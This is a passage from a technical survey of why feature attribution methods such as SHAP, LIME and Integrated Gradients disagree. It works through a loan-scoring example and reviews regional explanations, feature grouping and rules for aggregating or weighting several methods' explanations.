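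The next step is to compare baselines and value functions. The value function, $v(S)$ in the Shapley formula, can be interventional or conditional. An interventional value function replaces absent features with background values, regardless of which features are present. A conditional one averages the model's output only over values that are likely given the present features. The two give different Shapley values when features are correlated. Suppose a model returns $x_1$, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal in the data, with an average of 0. For an applicant with a value of 1 on both, the interventional Shapley values are 1 and 0, because the model never uses $x_2$. The conditional ones are 0.5 and 0.5, because knowing $x_2$ reveals $x_1$.

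An auditor who wants to know which columns the model uses needs the interventional version, although it tests the model on unrealistic combinations of values, such as a high income with a low earner's spending. TreeSHAP, the fast version of SHAP for tree ensembles, offers both an interventional option and one that follows the trees' splits, so two analysts can report different "TreeSHAP values" for the same model. For tabular data, Sarpong and Commey recommend reporting the interventional version by default.

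SHAP and Integrated Gradients scores sum to the prediction minus the reference output, so comparing the sums is another quick check. In the loan example with four features, the scores sum to +0.10 under method A, +0.10 under B and −0.60 under C. If all three methods have this property, C must use a different output or a different reference from A and B. For example, C might compare the applicant with typical approved customers, while A and B use everyone who applied. Then C's −0.60 for late payments would not contradict A's −0.15, and a vote among the three would be meaningless. Equal sums do not prove that A and B share a reference, and the check does not work for plain gradients or LIME.

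To measure approximation error, the analyst compares each attribution with a much longer run of the same method. In a sample report on an image classifier, Sarpong and Commey compare Integrated Gradients at 200 steps with a run at 2,000 steps and put the error below 1%. If the longer runs of the conflicting methods agree, the conflict came from approximation error.

Few pairs of methods will pass every step, because two methods with identical settings throughout would be nearly the same method. For example, KernelSHAP and LIME both fit a weighted linear model, but they weight the altered copies differently, so they can conflict even with the same output and background data. The protocol is therefore more useful for finding the cause of a conflict than for confirming that the conflict is real. The remedy is then often simple, such as rerunning C with the reference that A and B use.

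### Conflicts caused by interactions

Methods with the same output, reference and value function can still disagree if features interact. In the two-feature credit model, raising the reference applicant's income alone adds 12 points, and shortening the account alone subtracts 4. These effects sum to 8 points, but making both changes adds only 4. The interaction accounts for the remaining −4, which methods assign by different rules.

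| Treatment of the interaction | Income | Account age | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out (partial dependence) | +12 | −4 | +8 |
| Split equally (SHAP) | +10 | −6 | +4 |
| Counted in full for both features (permutation importance) | +8 | −8 | 0 |

Partial dependence sets one feature to the applicant's value and averages the prediction over the background data. Permutation importance keeps the applicant's other values and measures how the prediction changes when one feature takes background values. Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations*, proved that these two methods and SHAP agree whenever the model is additive, meaning a sum of separate feature effects with no interactions. Any disagreement among the three on the same background data therefore shows that the model contains interactions, which a vote among the methods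 would not reveal.

The result does not cover plain gradients, which usually disagree with SHAP even on an additive model.

Explaining a different model output sometimes removes the interaction. Logistic regression is additive in the log-odds but not in the probability, so the three methods agree when they explain the log-odds and can disagree when they explain the probability. For more complicated models, researchers have developed methods that split the data into regions with weaker interactions or merge the interacting features into groups.

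### Splitting the data into regions

If the bank compares the applicant only with people who also have two-year-old accounts and earn $40,000 on average, the reference score is 8. Partial dependence, SHAP and permutation importance now all give income +8 and account age 0. The methods agree because account age no longer varies and so cannot interact with anything.

FD-Trees, the method of Laberge and colleagues, finds such regions automatically. It takes a trained model and a sample of rows (600 in their experiments), combines feature values from every pair of rows, and records how the prediction changes. It then grows a decision tree. At each node, it tries splits on the features that interact most and keeps the split with the lowest total disagreement between partial dependence and permutation importance across the two sides, or the lowest total of a similar interaction measure. A tree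 of depth 3 has at most eight regions. The user then explains each prediction against the background rows from its own region.

Laberge and colleagues tested 540 trees on six datasets, including one on credit card defaults, with random forests and gradient-boosted trees as the models. Predictions vary less within a small region, so the attributions and the distance between them both shrink. Even randomly chosen splits consistently reduced the measured disagreement. Laberge and colleagues therefore compared FD-Trees with random trees and with ordinary decision trees fitted to the model's predictions. The ordinary trees produced the smallest attributions, but FD-Trees reduced disagreement significantly more than either alternative, so the gain probably did not come only from smaller attributions.

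The regions can also explain why methods conflict. In a random forest that predicted hourly bicycle rentals, the feature for working days ranked second under permutation importance and fourth under SHAP, and had no importance under partial dependence. Every FD-Tree on this dataset split on that feature first. The hour had its largest effect at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days. The working-day feature changed the effect of the hour but had no separate effect, which is why the three methods ranked it so differently.

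*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to conflicts caused by correlated features, including conflicts between interventional and conditional value functions. The user supplies a model, a sample of rows, and the two kinds of explanation that should agree. The algorithm tries up to 40 thresholds per feature, picks the split that most reduces the disagreement between the two explanations, and repeats this within each resulting region. It then undoes splits that improve agreement too little.

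One of their examples is the model $3X_1X_2 + X_3 + 2X_4$, in which $X_2$ and $X_3$ are each either −1 or 1, and $X_4$ tends to be higher when $X_3$ is 1. On the whole dataset, the effect of $X_1$ is zero if the method averages over $X_2$, and $3x_1x_2$ if it includes the interaction. After splitting on $X_2$, both approaches give $3x_1$ where $X_2$ is 1 and $-3x_1$ where it is −1. For $X_4$, a conditional explanation adds credit for the information $X_4$ carries about $X_3$. Splitting on $X_3$ removes that credit, because $X_3$ is constant within each region.

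On the bicycle data, Herbinger and colleagues measured how much of the original disagreement remained in rows that the algorithm had not used to find the regions. These are the results for the gradient-boosted model:

| Explanations compared | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curves for single rows and their average | 30% | 12% | 4% |
| Global importance with and without interactions | 42% | 16% | 6% |
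| Average curves with and without correlations | 36% | 16% | 11% |
| Global importance with and without correlations | 26% | 6% | 3% |

Across three models (this one, a random forest and a neural network), 2% to 16% of the disagreement remained at depth 3. These reductions are large, but the percentages probably overstate the gain because they include the effect of smaller attributions within regions. They also concern effect curves and global importance, not whether LIME and SHAP agree on one applicant's top features.

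The main drawback is a more complicated explanation. Eight regions mean eight importance rankings, and a reader has to know which one applies. Two nearly identical applicants on either side of a split have different references, so they can get quite different attributions even if the model treats them almost alike. GRANITE's memory use also quadruples when the number of rows doubles.

Regions work best when an effect changes abruptly, as it does between working days and other days. In the credit model, each extra year of account age makes income count slightly more, so a few regions would remove only part of the interaction.

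Regional explanations also change the question. The bank's original comparison explained a difference of 4 points, while the comparison with two-year-old accounts explains a difference of 8. Account age scores zero in the second comparison only because all the accounts are the same age. An applicant who sees that zero without a description of the region could wrongly conclude that account age does not matter.

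### Merging features into groups

Grouping keeps the original reference and changes what counts as a feature. If the bank treats income and account age as one feature, that feature gets +4 under all three rules, because the interaction now lies inside the group. *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Adaptive Feature Grouping* (Laberge and Ahmad, 2026) proves that interactions between groups cause the disagreements among a wide range of methods, including SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients.

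They proved the same for faithfulness metrics, which researchers often use to decide which method is best. These metrics can conflict, as the credit model shows. One possible test returns each feature separately to its reference value. Returning income lowers the score by 8 points and returning account age raises it by 8, exactly as permutation importance predicts. Another test starts from the reference applicant and changes one feature at a time, and partial dependence predicts those results exactly. A third test changes both features together and gives a difference of 4, and only the SHAP values add up to 4. Each method does best on one test, so choosing a metric in effect means choosing a method. Laberge and Ahmad showed that without interactions between groups, a single explanation is optimal under all the faithfulness metrics they considered.

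Their algorithm is called AGREED. According to Papernotes' *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Adaptive Feature Grouping*, an online summary of the paper, the algorithm takes a trained model and a sample of 50 to 1,000 rows and starts with every feature in its own group. In each round, it finds the group on which partial dependence and permutation importance disagree most, estimates how strongly that group interacts with the others, and merges it with the one it interacts with most. It stops when the disagreement falls below a threshold or it reaches a chosen number of groups. For images, it starts from small square patches, merges only neighbouring ones, and runs separately on each image.

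According to Papernotes, disagreement on a marketing dataset fell overall as the algorithm merged features, even between pairs of methods it had not used to choose the groups. Errors on three faithfulness metrics moved towards zero. On images, the adaptive groups produced less disagreement than fixed grids with the same average patch size. Papernotes does not give the size of these reductions, so they cannot be compared with GRANITE's percentages. Grouping helped less with deep boosted trees, which can contain interactions among many features.

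Grouping features loses detail. Merging every feature into one group would produce perfect agreement, but the only explanation left would be that the whole application caused the score. Even a group of two can hide what an applicant needs to know. From the +4 for income and account age, the applicant can't tell that the high income helped and the short account hurt. Laberge and Ahmad ask in their conference talk slides how to interpret a group's contribution. A bank can plot the prediction for different combinations of two features, such as income and account age, but such a plot becomes hard to read with three or more.

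Grouping is most useful when the features form a natural unit, such as income and debt, or when an interaction is too gradual to describe with a few regions. It works poorly if the bank has to give a rejected applicant one specific reason. The bank then still has to choose a reference and a rule for dividing the interaction, and it should state both along with the reason.

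## Averaging scores and ranks with an equal vote for each method

When several methods explain the same output against the same reference and still conflict, the simplest response is to combine their scores into one list and give each method the same weight. To do this, an analyst has to choose the methods, put their scores on a common scale, decide how to treat opposite signs and pick a rule for combining the numbers. Each choice can change which feature comes first.

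In the loan example, suppose that A, B and C have passed the checks on output and reference. C's scores have a different sum from those of A and B, but that would be harmless if C were a method like LIME. Four ways of combining the three lists then give these results:

| Feature | Mean magnitude | Mean with sign | Average rank | Mean magnitude ÷ spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 0.317 | −0.317 | 1.67 | 3.1 |
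| Income | 0.300 | +0.300 | 2.00 | 2.0 |
| Late payments | 0.283 | −0.217 | 2.67 | 1.3 |
| Account age | 0.100 | +0.100 | 3.67 | 1.4 |

### Putting the scores on one scale

If C reported its scores in percentage points, late payments would get −60 instead of −0.60, and the average of the three lists would be little more than a copy of C's. The usual remedy is to divide each score by the sum of that method's magnitudes:

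$$\tilde\phi_i = \frac{\phi_i}{\sum_k |\phi_k|}.$$

*MESD* (2026), which proposes a measure of how fairly explanations treat different groups of people, uses this kind of scaling before combining SHAP with LIME. The magnitudes under A, B and C already sum to 1, so the formula leaves the loan scores unchanged. Dividing by the sum of the signed scores would be a mistake, because C's scores sum to −0.60 and every sign in its list would flip.

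Min-max scaling, another common choice, maps a method's lowest score to 0 and its highest to 1. If the scores are signed, the lowest is the strongest reason against approval, so debt would get 0 under both A and B. The averages would be 1.00 for income, 0.74 for account age, 0.32 for late payments and 0.18 for debt. The scaling alone would move debt from first place to last.

Min-max scaling can also distort comparisons between applicants. If an analyst scales each applicant's list separately, each top feature gets a 1 whether it decided the application or barely affected it. Bobek, Bałaga and Nalepa (2021), in *Towards Model-Agnostic Ensemble Explanations*, therefore scale a method's scores over the whole table of explanations.

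Some scaling methods first subtract an average, which can also change signs. If a method's scores averaged +0.10 over the dataset, a score of +0.05 for account age would become −0.05. Hryniewska-Guzik, Sawicki and Biecek (2024) warn of this in *NormEnsembleXAI* and compare three kinds of scaling. They combined twelve attribution methods for the image classifier ResNet-18 on 500 ImageNet pictures, and measured faithfulness by removing pixels in order of importance (a lower score is better). The single methods scored 0.051 on average. Taking the mean of the methods' scaled attributions gave 0.023 when they scaled by the standard deviation, with or without subtracting the average first, but 0.061 when they subtracted the median and divided by the interquartile range.

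### Opposite signs

The three methods give late payments scores of −0.15, +0.10 and −0.60. The mean of the signed scores is −0.217, and the mean of their magnitudes is 0.283. The signed mean is closer to zero because B's positive score partly cancels the two negative ones, whereas the mean magnitude counts B's score toward the importance of late payments despite its opposite sign.

Signed scores can cancel completely when averaged. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a feature with scores $v$, $v$ and $-2v$. The mean is zero, the same as for an irrelevant feature, although every method gave the feature a magnitude of at least $v$. Averaging magnitudes prevents this but removes the direction, which a rejected applicant needs to know. The analyst can still report the signs separately, for example that two of the three methods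 count late payments against the applicant.

A third option is to keep only positive scores. In *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability*, Rieger and Hansen (2019) did this for photographs, where the question is usually which part of the picture led the network to its label. They compared filtered and unfiltered versions of the methods that produce negative scores and found negligible differences on their metrics. For the loan, the same filter would remove debt from the explanation and keep late payments only because of B's +0.10.

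### The mean and its error guarantee

With $J$ methods, the mean score of feature $i$ is

$$\bar\phi_i = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\phi_i^{(j)}.$$

Debt has the highest mean magnitude in the loan example, although only B ranks it first. A ranks income first and C ranks late payments first, but both rank debt second. Debt's lead is small, and income would have come first if C had given debt a magnitude of 0.14 instead of 0.20.

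Rieger and Hansen prove that the mean is at least as accurate as the typical method. They assume that a true explanation $\phi^*$ exists and measure error by squared distance from it. Then

$$\frac{1}{J}\sum_j \lVert\phi^{(j)}-\phi^*\rVert^2 = \lVert\bar\phi-\phi^*\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{J}\sum_j \lVert\phi^{(j)}-\bar\phi\rVert^2.$$

The left side is the average error of the methods. The last term measures how far the methods lie from their mean. It cannot be negative, so the error of the mean cannot exceed the average error.

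Suppose C's magnitudes happen to be the true ones. A then has an error of 0.335, B 0.345 and C zero, for an average of 0.227. The mean has an error of 0.139, which is lower than the average error but much higher than C's. The proof therefore supports choosing the mean over a method picked at random, but not over the best method. It also holds for any list of numbers in place of $\phi^*$, even a nonsensical one, so it cannot show that the mean is close to what the model computes. If the methods measure different quantities, they have no common $\phi^*$.

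Equal weights are easier to justify when all the lists estimate the same thing. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) considers one attribution method applied to many models trained independently in the same way. A feature's score then has the same expected value in every model, and the equal-weight mean is the only unbiased linear combination that treats the models alike. The same reasoning applies to reruns of SHAP with fresh background samples, where averaging reduces sampling noise.

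*Clarity in complexity* (Mitruț, Moise and colleagues, 2024) proposes aggregation as a remedy for disagreement, and uses "disagreement" to mean both conflict between methods and variation between repeated explanations from one method. The case for averaging is much stronger for the second. Averaging more runs of SHAP brings the result closer to a defined quantity, the exact Shapley values, whereas adding more methods only brings it closer to the average of whatever methods the analyst chose to include.

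### Dividing by the spread

Rieger and Hansen's second rule reduces the score of features on which the methods disagree:

$$\phi_i^{\text{spread}} = \frac{\bar\phi_i}{\sigma_i+\varepsilon},$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of feature $i$'s scores across the methods and $\varepsilon$ is a constant that prevents division by very small numbers. With $\varepsilon$ at zero, the loan scores are 3.1 for debt, 2.0 for income, 1.4 for account age and 1.3 for late payments. Late payments, the most disputed feature, fall to last place, behind a feature that never scores above 0.20.

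This is hard to defend for a loan decision. The methods' disagreement about late payments makes the importance of late payments uncertain, but it isn't evidence that their importance is low. If C is right, the rule ranks the main reason for the rejection last.

The constant $\varepsilon$ controls how much the spread matters. Rieger and Hansen tried one, ten and a hundred times the average spread over the dataset and chose ten. For the four loan features, ten times the average spread is 1.36. With $\varepsilon$ set to 1.36, the scores are 0.22 for debt, 0.20 for income, 0.18 for late payments and 0.07 for account age, the same order as the plain mean. Late payments come last only if $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.013, a tenth of the average spread. So the version Rieger and Hansen tested was probably close to a plain mean, which fits their results.

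They tested both rules on five ImageNet classifiers. Their ensemble combined five methods: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation (a gradient that drops negative signals on the way back through the network) and Grad-CAM (a coarse heatmap from the network's convolutional layers). To test faithfulness, they divided each image into about 300 segments, replaced them with an uninformative fill in order of attributed importance, and recorded how early the network's output fell. A higher score means that the explanation ranked the relevant segments nearer the top.

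| Network | Best single method | Mean | Mean ÷ spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 78.7 (Grad-CAM) | 79.9 | 80.4 |
| ResNet101 | 77.8 (Grad-CAM) | 81.1 | 81.2 |
| ResNet50 | 80.9 (Guided Backpropagation) | 80.9 | 81.0 |
| VGG19 | 86.1 (Grad-CAM) | 86.6 | 86.7 |
| Xception | 75.0 (SmoothGrad) | 76.7 | 76.7 |

The mean beat the best single method by up to 3.3 points and tied with it on ResNet50. These gains are small, but the comparison favors the single method, because nobody knows in advance which one will be best. Choosing Grad-CAM based on the first two networks would have given a score of 73.5 on Xception, 3.2 points below the mean.

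The advantage was smaller on simpler images. For small networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, Rieger and Hansen removed random sets of pixels and checked whether the drop in output matched the sum of those pixels' scores. Both ensembles beat every individual method on clothing, but Guided Backpropagation did as well as the mean ensemble on digits.

They also tested whether averaging makes explanations harder to manipulate. An attacker who knew the network and the ensemble made almost invisible changes to 100 images so that each image's explanation would resemble that of a different image. The correlation with the attacker's target explanation rose by 0.54 for the mean of three methods, compared with 0.74 to 0.82 for single methods. The overlap in the top 10% of pixels rose by 0.24, compared with 0.40 to 0.49. This is good evidence that averaging makes manipulation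 harder, but the test did not measure faithfulness.

Averaging improves stability less when changes to the input are random rather than adversarial. Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, measured how far attributions moved under small random changes to the input. On four of five networks, the best single method was more stable than either of Rieger and Hansen's averaging rules. On ResNet18, for example, attributions moved by 0.483 with Guided Backpropagation, 0.529 with the mean and 0.518 with the spread-scaled mean. The exception was MobileNetV2, where they moved by 0.586 and 0.568 with the two averaging rules and by 0.747 with the best single method. Decker and colleagues got better results by choosing weights separately for each prediction.

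### Averaging ranks

Analysts can avoid the problem of scale by averaging ranks instead of scores. If $r_i^{(j)}$ is the rank of feature $i$ under method $j$, with 1 for the most important, the average rank is

$$\bar r_i = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} r_i^{(j)}.$$

Sorting features by this number is equivalent to a Borda count, a voting rule that adds up each candidate's ranks. For the loan, this gives the same order as the mean magnitude: debt, income, late payments, account age.

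Ranks discard the distances between scores. C's top two features have magnitudes of 0.60 and 0.20, and B's second and third have 0.25 and 0.20, but each pair is one rank apart. This matters more when a dataset has many irrelevant features, because small random differences among them become large differences in rank.

Banegas-Luna, Martínez-Cortés and Pérez-Sánchez (2023), in *Fighting the disagreement in Explainable Machine Learning with consensus*, tested this on four synthetic datasets. Each had between 20 and 75 features, but only three or four determined the outcome. In one, the outcome was $F_{19}^4 - F_{21}^3 + F_{24}^2 - F_{26}$ and the other 26 features were noise. They trained five kinds of model on each dataset, explained the models with six methods, including LIME, Shapley values and permutation importance, and checked whether the relevant features reached the top five.

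Average rank succeeded in only 2 of the 20 tests, while the plain mean of the scores was nearly perfect. One reason was that permutation importance gave many features a score of zero, so the order of these tied features was arbitrary. Counting how often each feature appeared among a method's top few worked better than average rank but worse than the mean.

The test is an imperfect measure of faithfulness because it gives high scores to explanations that recover the rule behind the data, whether or not the model learned that rule. Some models clearly had not learned it; the nearest-neighbour model for the formula above explained only about half of the variation in the outcome. But this weakness affects all the combination rules alike, so the gap between the mean and average rank is still informative for data with many noise features.

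The order of two features by average rank can also depend on which other features are included. Suppose two methods rank income first and debt second, while a third ranks debt first and income last. With four features, income's ranks are 1, 1 and 4 and debt's are 2, 2 and 1, so debt wins with an average of 1.67 against 2. If the analyst drops the other two features, income's ranks become 1, 1 and 2, and income wins with 1.33 against 1.67. Splitting another feature, such as home ownership, into three columns could therefore change the order of income and debt.

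### Pairwise majorities

The Condorcet method avoids this by comparing two features at a time. Feature $i$ beats feature $k$ if more methods rank $i$ above $k$ than the reverse:

$$\#\{j : r_i^{(j)} < r_k^{(j)}\} > \#\{j : r_k^{(j)} < r_i^{(j)}\}.$$

A feature that beats every other one is the Condorcet winner. On the loan, this is debt, which beats income because B and C rank it higher, late payments because A and B do, and account age because all three methods do. Income beats late payments and late payments beat account age, both by two to one, so the full order is again the one given by the mean.

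In the earlier example, where the third method ranks income last, income is the Condorcet winner but debt has the better average rank. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016) gives another case where a Borda count misses the Condorcet winner. Neither result is a mistake; they differ because only the Borda count takes into account how far down the third method ranks income.

Some sets of rankings have no Condorcet winner. Suppose three other methods rank the main features like this:

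| Method | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | Income | Debt | Late payments |
| E | Debt | Late payments | Income |
| F | Late payments | Income | Debt |

Income ranks above debt under D and F, debt ranks above late payments under D and E, and late payments rank above income under E and F. These majorities form a cycle, so no order of the three features agrees with all of them. Averaging the ranks ties all three features at 2.

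Kemeny's method always produces at least one order. *Rank Aggregation Using Scoring Rules* (2022) explains that a Kemeny ranking minimises the average swap distance to the input rankings. The swap distance between two rankings is the number of feature pairs they put in opposite orders. For the cycle, the rankings from D, E and F tie for the smallest average distance, so the analyst still has to pick one. Kemeny's method is also slow for long lists. Four features have 24 possible orders, but the 17 in Pratama and Tseng's loan model have about 356 trillion. *What are the best systems?* (2022), which ranks language systems across many tests, uses the Borda count as a fast approximation.

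In *Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations*, Xu, Anguita and colleagues (2026) compared several of these rules, including the Schulze method, which resolves cycles by the strength of the majorities. They combined ten attribution methods, masked the 20 most important patches of each image and measured how well the network still classified it. A lower score means the explanation found patches the network needed.

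| Rule | ImageNet | DermaMNIST (skin lesions) |
|---|---|---|
| Best single method | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| Simple averaging | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| Borda count | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| Kemeny | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| Schulze | 0.39 | 0.55 |

Both columns are for ResNet-18. None of the four rules beat the best single method on ImageNet, and two beat it on skin lesions, but by only 0.01. Borda and Kemeny beat simple averaging on both datasets and Schulze beat it on skin lesions, so ranks did better relative to averaging here than in the synthetic test. This is likely because the result here depends only on which 20 patches are selected, not on their order. The ensembles improved when Xu and colleagues first filtered out some of the methods, which amounts to giving those methods zero weight.

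Studies conflict on whether an equal-weight ensemble can beat its best member. It usually did in Rieger and Hansen's experiments but usually did not in those of Xu and colleagues. Hryniewska-Guzik and colleagues found that, for every type of metric, at least one single method beat the ensembles, but the best method varied by metric. An equal-weight ensemble is therefore a reasonable choice for someone who cannot test the methods, but anyone who can test them on their own model has reason to include the single methods in the comparison.

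### Penalising opposite signs

Vascotto and colleagues (2024) designed a rank-based ensemble that lowers a feature's place when the methods disagree about its sign. They rank features by magnitude and compute

$$s_i = \frac{\sum_j w_i^{(j)} r_i^{(j)}}{\sum_j w_i^{(j)}}\,(1+\lambda n_i), \qquad w_i^{(j)} = \frac{\sigma^{(j)}}{\sqrt{|m^{(j)}|\,|\phi_i^{(j)}|}}.$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of methods that disagree on the sign of feature $i$, $\lambda$ is 0.15, and $m^{(j)}$ and $\sigma^{(j)}$ are the mean and standard deviation of method $j$'s scores. Lower values of $s_i$ mean more important features. Each method has one ranking, but the method's weight varies by feature. Small scores get large weights, so a method that rates a feature as nearly irrelevant can push it down the list.

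For the loan, the weighted ranks before the penalty are 1.66 for debt, 1.91 for income, 3.32 for late payments and 3.75 for account age. The penalty for B's positive sign then multiplies the value for late payments by 1.15, which raises it to 3.82 and moves late payments to last place.

This result is questionable for two reasons. C gives late payments by far their largest score, and the formula therefore gives C the least weight on that feature, only 8%. The penalty also multiplies a rank, so the result depends on whether ranks start at 0 or 1. Starting at 0, as most programming languages do, gives 2.67 for late payments and 2.75 for account age, so late payments stay third.

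Vascotto and colleagues (2024) tested the ensemble on eight tabular datasets. It combined DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards through the network. They made at least 100 slightly altered copies of each row that resembled real data, and kept those the network put in the same class as the original. The robustness score was the average Spearman correlation between the explanation of the original row and those of the altered rows. On Adult, an income dataset, the ensemble's score was between the lowest and highest scores of its components. They also checked whether robust explanations tended to occur where three different networks predicted the same class, but neither test measures faithfulness.

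They propose that no ensemble can be more robust than its most robust component. Decker and colleagues' MobileNetV2 result suggests that this is not always true, though they used a different measure of stability. Averaging can cancel errors when the components make different ones.

The ensemble leaves out LIME and SHAP because they are unstable. A later comparison by the same team supports this concern. On five datasets, with all methods applied to the same neural networks, average robustness was 18–56% for LIME, 9–36% for SHAP and 79–98% for DeepLIFT. But without LIME and SHAP, the ensemble does not address the common conflict between them.

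### Combining several models

Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Beyond single-model XAI*, which extended the idea from several methods to several models. They trained a nearest-neighbour classifier, a random forest and a neural network on each of the five datasets. They used DeepLIFT to explain the network and devised new attribution methods for the other two models. The nearest-neighbour method compares an applicant's distance from similar people in each class, feature by feature. The random-forest method adds up scores for the features used along each tree's decision path.

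They scaled each list of scores to unit length and averaged the signed scores. If one model predicted a different class from the other two, they reversed the signs of its scores before averaging so that all three lists explained the same class. They did not use the penalty from 2024, and they list the cancellation of $v$, $v$ and $-2v$ as a problem for future work.

The combined explanation was less robust than the best single model's on all five datasets. Its average robustness ranged from 66% to 85%. On white wine it scored 66.7%, barely above the random forest's 66.6% and far below the neural network's 93.0%. Vascotto and colleagues (2025) also tested how well robustness identified the cases on which the three models agreed. The combination tied for the best result on the cancer dataset, where the models disagreed on only 4 of the 50 test cases, but was not the best on any other dataset.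 They did not test faithfulness.

An explanation averaged across several models also doesn't describe the decision rule of any one of them. If the bank uses only the neural network to decide on loans, two thirds of the explanation describes models that had no part in the decision. Averaging makes more sense when the bank also combines the models' predictions, or when the aim is to learn about the data.

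### Related methods count twice

Giving each method an equal vote is fair only if the methods are about equally different from one another. Krishna and colleagues found that, on COMPAS, Gradient×Input tends to agree with Integrated Gradients, and the plain gradient tends to agree with SmoothGrad. An analyst who averages Gradient×Input, Integrated Gradients and LIME is therefore in effect giving one approach two votes.

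In the loan example, adding a near-copy of one method is enough to choose the winner. These are the mean magnitudes:

| Ensemble | Debt | Income | Late payments | Account age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.317 | 0.300 | 0.283 | 0.100 |
| A twice, B, C | 0.313 | **0.350** | 0.250 | 0.088 |
| A, B twice, C | **0.350** | 0.288 | 0.238 | 0.125 |
| A, B, C twice | 0.288 | 0.263 | **0.363** | 0.088 |

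Whichever method appears twice, its top feature comes first. A bank that wanted to play down late payments could add a method similar to A or B and still describe the result as a consensus of four methods. Average ranks are less sensitive to duplication in this example. Debt has the best average rank in all three cases, though it ties with income when A appears twice.

Related methods also make a large ensemble look more reliable than it is. If the errors of $J$ methods have the same variance $\sigma^2$ and every pair has correlation $\rho$, the variance of the mean is

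$$\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{J}\right).$$

Averaging ten methods would cut the variance by 90% if their errors were independent, but it cuts the variance by only 18% when the errors have a correlation of 0.8, which is less than averaging two independent methods would achieve.

The ensembles in the literature contain many closely related methods. Hryniewska-Guzik and colleagues combine twelve methods, including KernelSHAP and Shapley value sampling, which estimate the same quantity. Xu and colleagues combine ten, including DeepLIFT and a SHAP variant of it. They acknowledge that voting theory assumes independent rankings, and they report that violating this assumption made no meaningful difference. But they tested this by training separate models on separate parts of the data, which makes the models more independent but leaves Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT as closely related as before,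 so the experiment does not rule out double counting.

A method can also gain extra votes by contributing more scores. In the study by Banegas-Luna and colleagues, permutation importance gave one score per feature for the whole dataset, while LIME gave one per feature for every row. If an analyst pools all these scores, LIME outvotes permutation importance by thousands to one. Averaging each method's scores over the rows before pooling gives each method an equal vote.

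The same approach works for related methods. The analyst can average Gradient×Input with Integrated Gradients and give the pair a single vote. Deciding which methods are related takes judgment, since KernelSHAP and LIME both fit a weighted linear model but often conflict. High agreement across many predictions suggests that two methods are related, although unrelated methods may also agree because both are right.

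The choice of methods can determine the result, so an averaged explanation should be reported with the names of its methods, the scaling and the combination rule. The report should also include the individual scores, because a mean of 0.283 for late payments could come from three methods that all gave about 0.28 or from scores of 0.15, 0.10 and 0.60. When the top features are as close as debt and income are here, the analyst can also report them without ranking one above the other.

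## Weighting methods by agreement or measured quality

An equal-weight average counts a poor attribution method as much as a good one. An analyst can instead give each method $j$ its own weight $\omega_j$ and compute

$$\phi^{\omega} = \sum_j \omega_j\,\phi^{(j)}, \qquad \omega_j \ge 0, \qquad \sum_j \omega_j = 1.$$

A method's weight can depend on how well it agrees with the other methods, or on how well it does in a test against the model.

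### Giving more weight to methods that agree

*AGREE* (Pirie, Wiratunga and colleagues, 2023) proposes a procedure of the same name that gives more weight to methods that agree with the rest. It turns each method's scores into ranks and compares every pair of methods. A method's confidence $a_j$ is its average agreement with all the methods, including itself.

The simplest version counts shared top-k features. In the loan example with k = 2, A and B share both features, while C shares only debt with each of them. A and B therefore each get about 36% of the weight, and C gets 29%. Debt still has the best average rank, but the average rank of late payments, C's main reason, worsens from 2.67 to 2.79. If C is the faithful method, the weighting makes the explanation worse.

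AGREE also makes the problem of related methods worse. If the ensemble includes a near-copy of A, equal weighting would give C 25% of the total weight. AGREE gives it 19%, because A and its copy raise each other's confidence.

Pirie and colleagues also tried all six agreement metrics of Krishna and colleagues, and the choice of metric can change which method looks like the outlier. For example, when measured by rank agreement on the top two features, A agrees more with C than with B, so A and C each get 37.5% of the weight and B gets 25%.

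Their own agreement measure compares an applicant's neighbours under A and B. It describes every applicant by the ranks that A gives their features, finds the five nearest to the applicant in question, and checks whether those five are also close under B's ranks. Each neighbour gets an alignment from 1 (nearest under B) to 0 (farthest under B). The score is the average alignment, with more weight on neighbours who are closer under A. For example, two neighbours at distances 0.1 and 0.3 under A, with alignments of 1 and 0.5 under B, give a score of (0.9 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5)/(0.9 + 0.7) = 0.78.

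This score can be high for methods that contradict each other. If B always reversed A's ranking, the distances between applicants would stay the same, and so would their neighbours. B would then score as high as an exact copy of A, even though B's most important feature would be A's least important. Pirie and colleagues count it as an advantage that neighbourhood alignment stayed high on film reviews with 500 features, where the overlap in top features often fell almost to zero. But low overlap may be the right result when methods select different words.

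The formula for the final combination contains a mistake. As printed, it multiplies every confidence $a_k$ by the same method's ranks $R_i$ and divides by the sum of the confidences, so the weights cancel and only the plain average rank remains. The intended formula is presumably

$$\bar R = \frac{\sum_j a_j R_j}{\sum_j a_j}.$$

The reported results differ between agreement metrics, so the code must have used the weights in some way.

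### Testing AGREE with a second model

To test AGREE, Pirie and colleagues trained neural networks on eight datasets and explained them with five methods, including LIME, Integrated Gradients and two versions of SHAP. They passed the combined importance values $w_i$ to a nearest-neighbour predictor, which bases each prediction on the five most similar cases. The importance values set how much each feature counts towards the distance between two cases:

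$$\mathrm{dist}(x,y)=\sqrt{\sum_i w_i\,(x_i-y_i)^2}.$$

They took stable or better predictions as a sign of a good consensus.

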